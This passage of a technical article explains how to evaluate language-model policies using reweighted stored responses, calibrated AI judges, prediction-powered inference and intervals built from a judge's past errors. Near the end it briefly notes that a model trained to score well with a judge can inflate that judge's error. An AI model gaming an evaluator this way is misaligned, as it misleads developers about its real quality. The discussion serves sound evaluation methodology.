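Yang and colleagues split the logarithm of a token's ratio into one part for the change in the model since it generated the token and another for the difference between the programs. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, the programs may also choose different subnetworks. With a 30-billion-parameter model of this type, the average mismatch per token stayed within a narrow band when the system refreshed the generating model after every training step. When it refreshed the model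 only every eight steps, the mismatch spiked above 0.03, and the estimated KL divergence per token exceeded 0.0028. These figures include the effect of training as well as the software gap. Wang and colleagues found 0.06% of sampled tokens outside the recomputed set, which does reflect software differences, but only for tokens near the cutoff.

Suppose the true ratio is 1 and each token's log-ratio has an independent, roughly normal error with standard deviation s. Over T tokens the variance of the log-ratio is Ts², and the effective sample size falls to a fraction e^(−Ts²):

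| Error per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.0000002% |

A KL divergence of 0.0028 per token corresponds to an error of about 0.075 per token, since the variance of a small log-ratio is roughly twice the divergence. At 500 tokens, that would reduce the effective sample size to 6% of the original sample. The clone's 26% corresponds to an error of about 0.07 per token over 300 tokens. But its largest ratios were more extreme than this model predicts, so a few badly scored responses may have caused much of the reduction.

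Token-level errors add up faster when they have the same sign than when their signs vary, for example when a fine-tuned reference model overestimates the probability of every token. Rescaling the weights would remove the total error if it were the same for every response, but it grows with length, so it changes the weight of long responses relative to short ones.

It is safest to take the denominator from the probabilities the generating program recorded when it sampled the response, because recomputing them later with different software gives the probabilities of a slightly different policy. For the numerator, Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking that repeated requests give the same value to within 10⁻⁷, and that the log-probabilities of the prompt and the response add up to that of the whole text.

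Many developers can't compute the ratios. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer teacher forcing for their chat models at the time of the benchmark. Among companies that host open models, they found only Fireworks AI's scoring reliable enough to use, and the clone's errors occurred on that service. A developer with the model's weights can run the calculation locally and control the software. For Best-of-N policies, ranks can replace probabilities.

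### Calibrating a judge on new responses

The direct method avoids all these problems by generating new responses, but it relies on the judge. In the benchmark, raw judge scores ranked 91% of pairs correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals from those scores never contained the true value. The judge's error was fairly stable, so it had little effect on the ranking but biased the estimated values.

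*Calibration* learns how to convert the judge's scores into the ratings that matter. Landesberg and Narayan fit a step function that never decreases, so a higher judge score never leads to a lower predicted rating. A second version first combines the score with the response's length, because judges often favour long answers. The final estimate is

average predicted rating of all responses + average of (actual rating − predicted rating) on the rated responses

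The second term corrects the average error of the predictions. The correction is unbiased, even when the judge is poor, if the rated responses are a random sample of the new policy's responses and each prediction comes from a model that did not train on that response's rating. To compute confidence intervals, Landesberg and Narayan refit the calibration on 2,000 resampled datasets, which brought coverage to about 95%. Treating the fitted calibration as exact gave coverage of 15% to 52%.

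Statisticians call this kind of correction *prediction-powered inference*. With m labels, unlimited judged responses and the best choice of how much to rely on the judge, the variance is

Var(label) × (1 − ρ²) / m

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the labels. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the labels. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, note that the gains in practice are often small or negligible. A judge may be informative on some prompts and misleading on others, so that its overall correlation with the labels is near zero. They propose using its predictions only where they help, and applying the same filter to labelled and unlabelled data to keep the estimate unbiased.

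Calibrating once and reusing the result for several policies requires fewer ratings, but it assumes that the judge makes the same average error on each policy. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing this assumption with 50 to 200 ratings of each new policy's responses. In their test, which used GPT-5's ratings for a quarter of the sample, the clone, premium and parallel-universe policies passed, but the calibrated judge overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini was calibrated on another model's code and then overestimated its own pass rate by 0.065.

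### Learning from a judge's past errors

A developer may have no human labels for a new model but many for earlier ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) uses the judge's errors on earlier models to estimate its likely error on the new one.

For each earlier model, they subtract its win rate according to the judge from its win rate according to people. They then add one of the lowest and one of the highest of these gaps to the new model's judged win rate to get the two ends of an interval. With about 73 earlier models and a target of 90% coverage, they use the third-lowest and third-highest gaps. If the judge gives the new model a win rate of 0.55 and these gaps are −0.02 and 0.01, the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.56.

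The guarantee assumes *task exchangeability*, which here means that the new model's gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 74. It therefore has a 6/74 chance, or about 8%, of being among the three lowest or three highest. This simple version covers the win rate that would be measured from people's votes in a sample like the earlier ones. To cover the underlying win rate, Tan and Zrnic widen the interval to allow for sampling error in the gaps.

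The test of the simple and wider versions used 280,737 Arena comparisons with votes from people and from a reward model, and left out each of 73 models in turn. Intervals that treated the reward model's votes as human votes covered only 19% of the models' win rates. The simple version covered 91.8%, with a median width of 0.032, and the wider version covered all of them, with a median width of 0.067. An interval from fresh human labels would need about 600 comparisons to reach a width of 0.067.

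The 91.8% coverage follows from the test's design, so it can't show whether new models resemble old ones. When each of the 73 models is treated in turn as the new one, the three with the lowest gaps and the three with the highest always fall outside their intervals, leaving 67 of 73, or 91.8%. A better test would use only earlier models to predict later ones. Tan and Zrnic ran this kind of test on opinion surveys, where intervals built from 2016 gaps covered 97% of the 2020 results, against a target of 85%.

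### Old labels or new responses

Reweighting is most useful when human labels are expensive and the new policy is close to the old one. It needs no new labels, and for similar policies an old comparison can be worth more than a fresh one. But for the premium policy, 4,961 stored responses had an effective sample size of about 35, so reweighting them would save roughly the cost of labelling 35 new responses. Rating new responses with a cheap judge also saves money. In the Arena benchmark, having GPT-5 rate everything would have cost $55, while the cheap judge with 5% of GPT-5's ratings cost $4.05 and ranked 99% of pairs correctly with the full set of prompts.

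Model access is usually another reason to generate new responses instead of reweighting stored ones. Anyone who can compute the probability of a stored response can normally generate a new one, but many people who can generate responses can't get their probabilities. Agents whose actions have real effects are an exception, because generating a new response may mean sending an email or changing a database.

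Judge bias is the best reason to keep using old human labels. Reweighting uses people's choices, so a judge's bias toward long answers or its own style doesn't affect the result. This matters most when a developer has trained the new model to score well with the judge. The judge's error is then likely to be larger than on any earlier model, which breaks task exchangeability and makes an old calibration unreliable.

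A small set of fresh human labels can reveal such a bias if it is large. With win-or-lose labels, the difference between label and prediction typically has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so an audit of 200 comparisons would have a standard error of 0.03 and reliably detect only biases of about 0.09 or more. The same labels can also narrow the estimate. Tan and Zrnic suggest computing one interval from the fresh labels and another from the judge's past errors, splitting the permitted error rate between the two, and keeping the range where they overlap.
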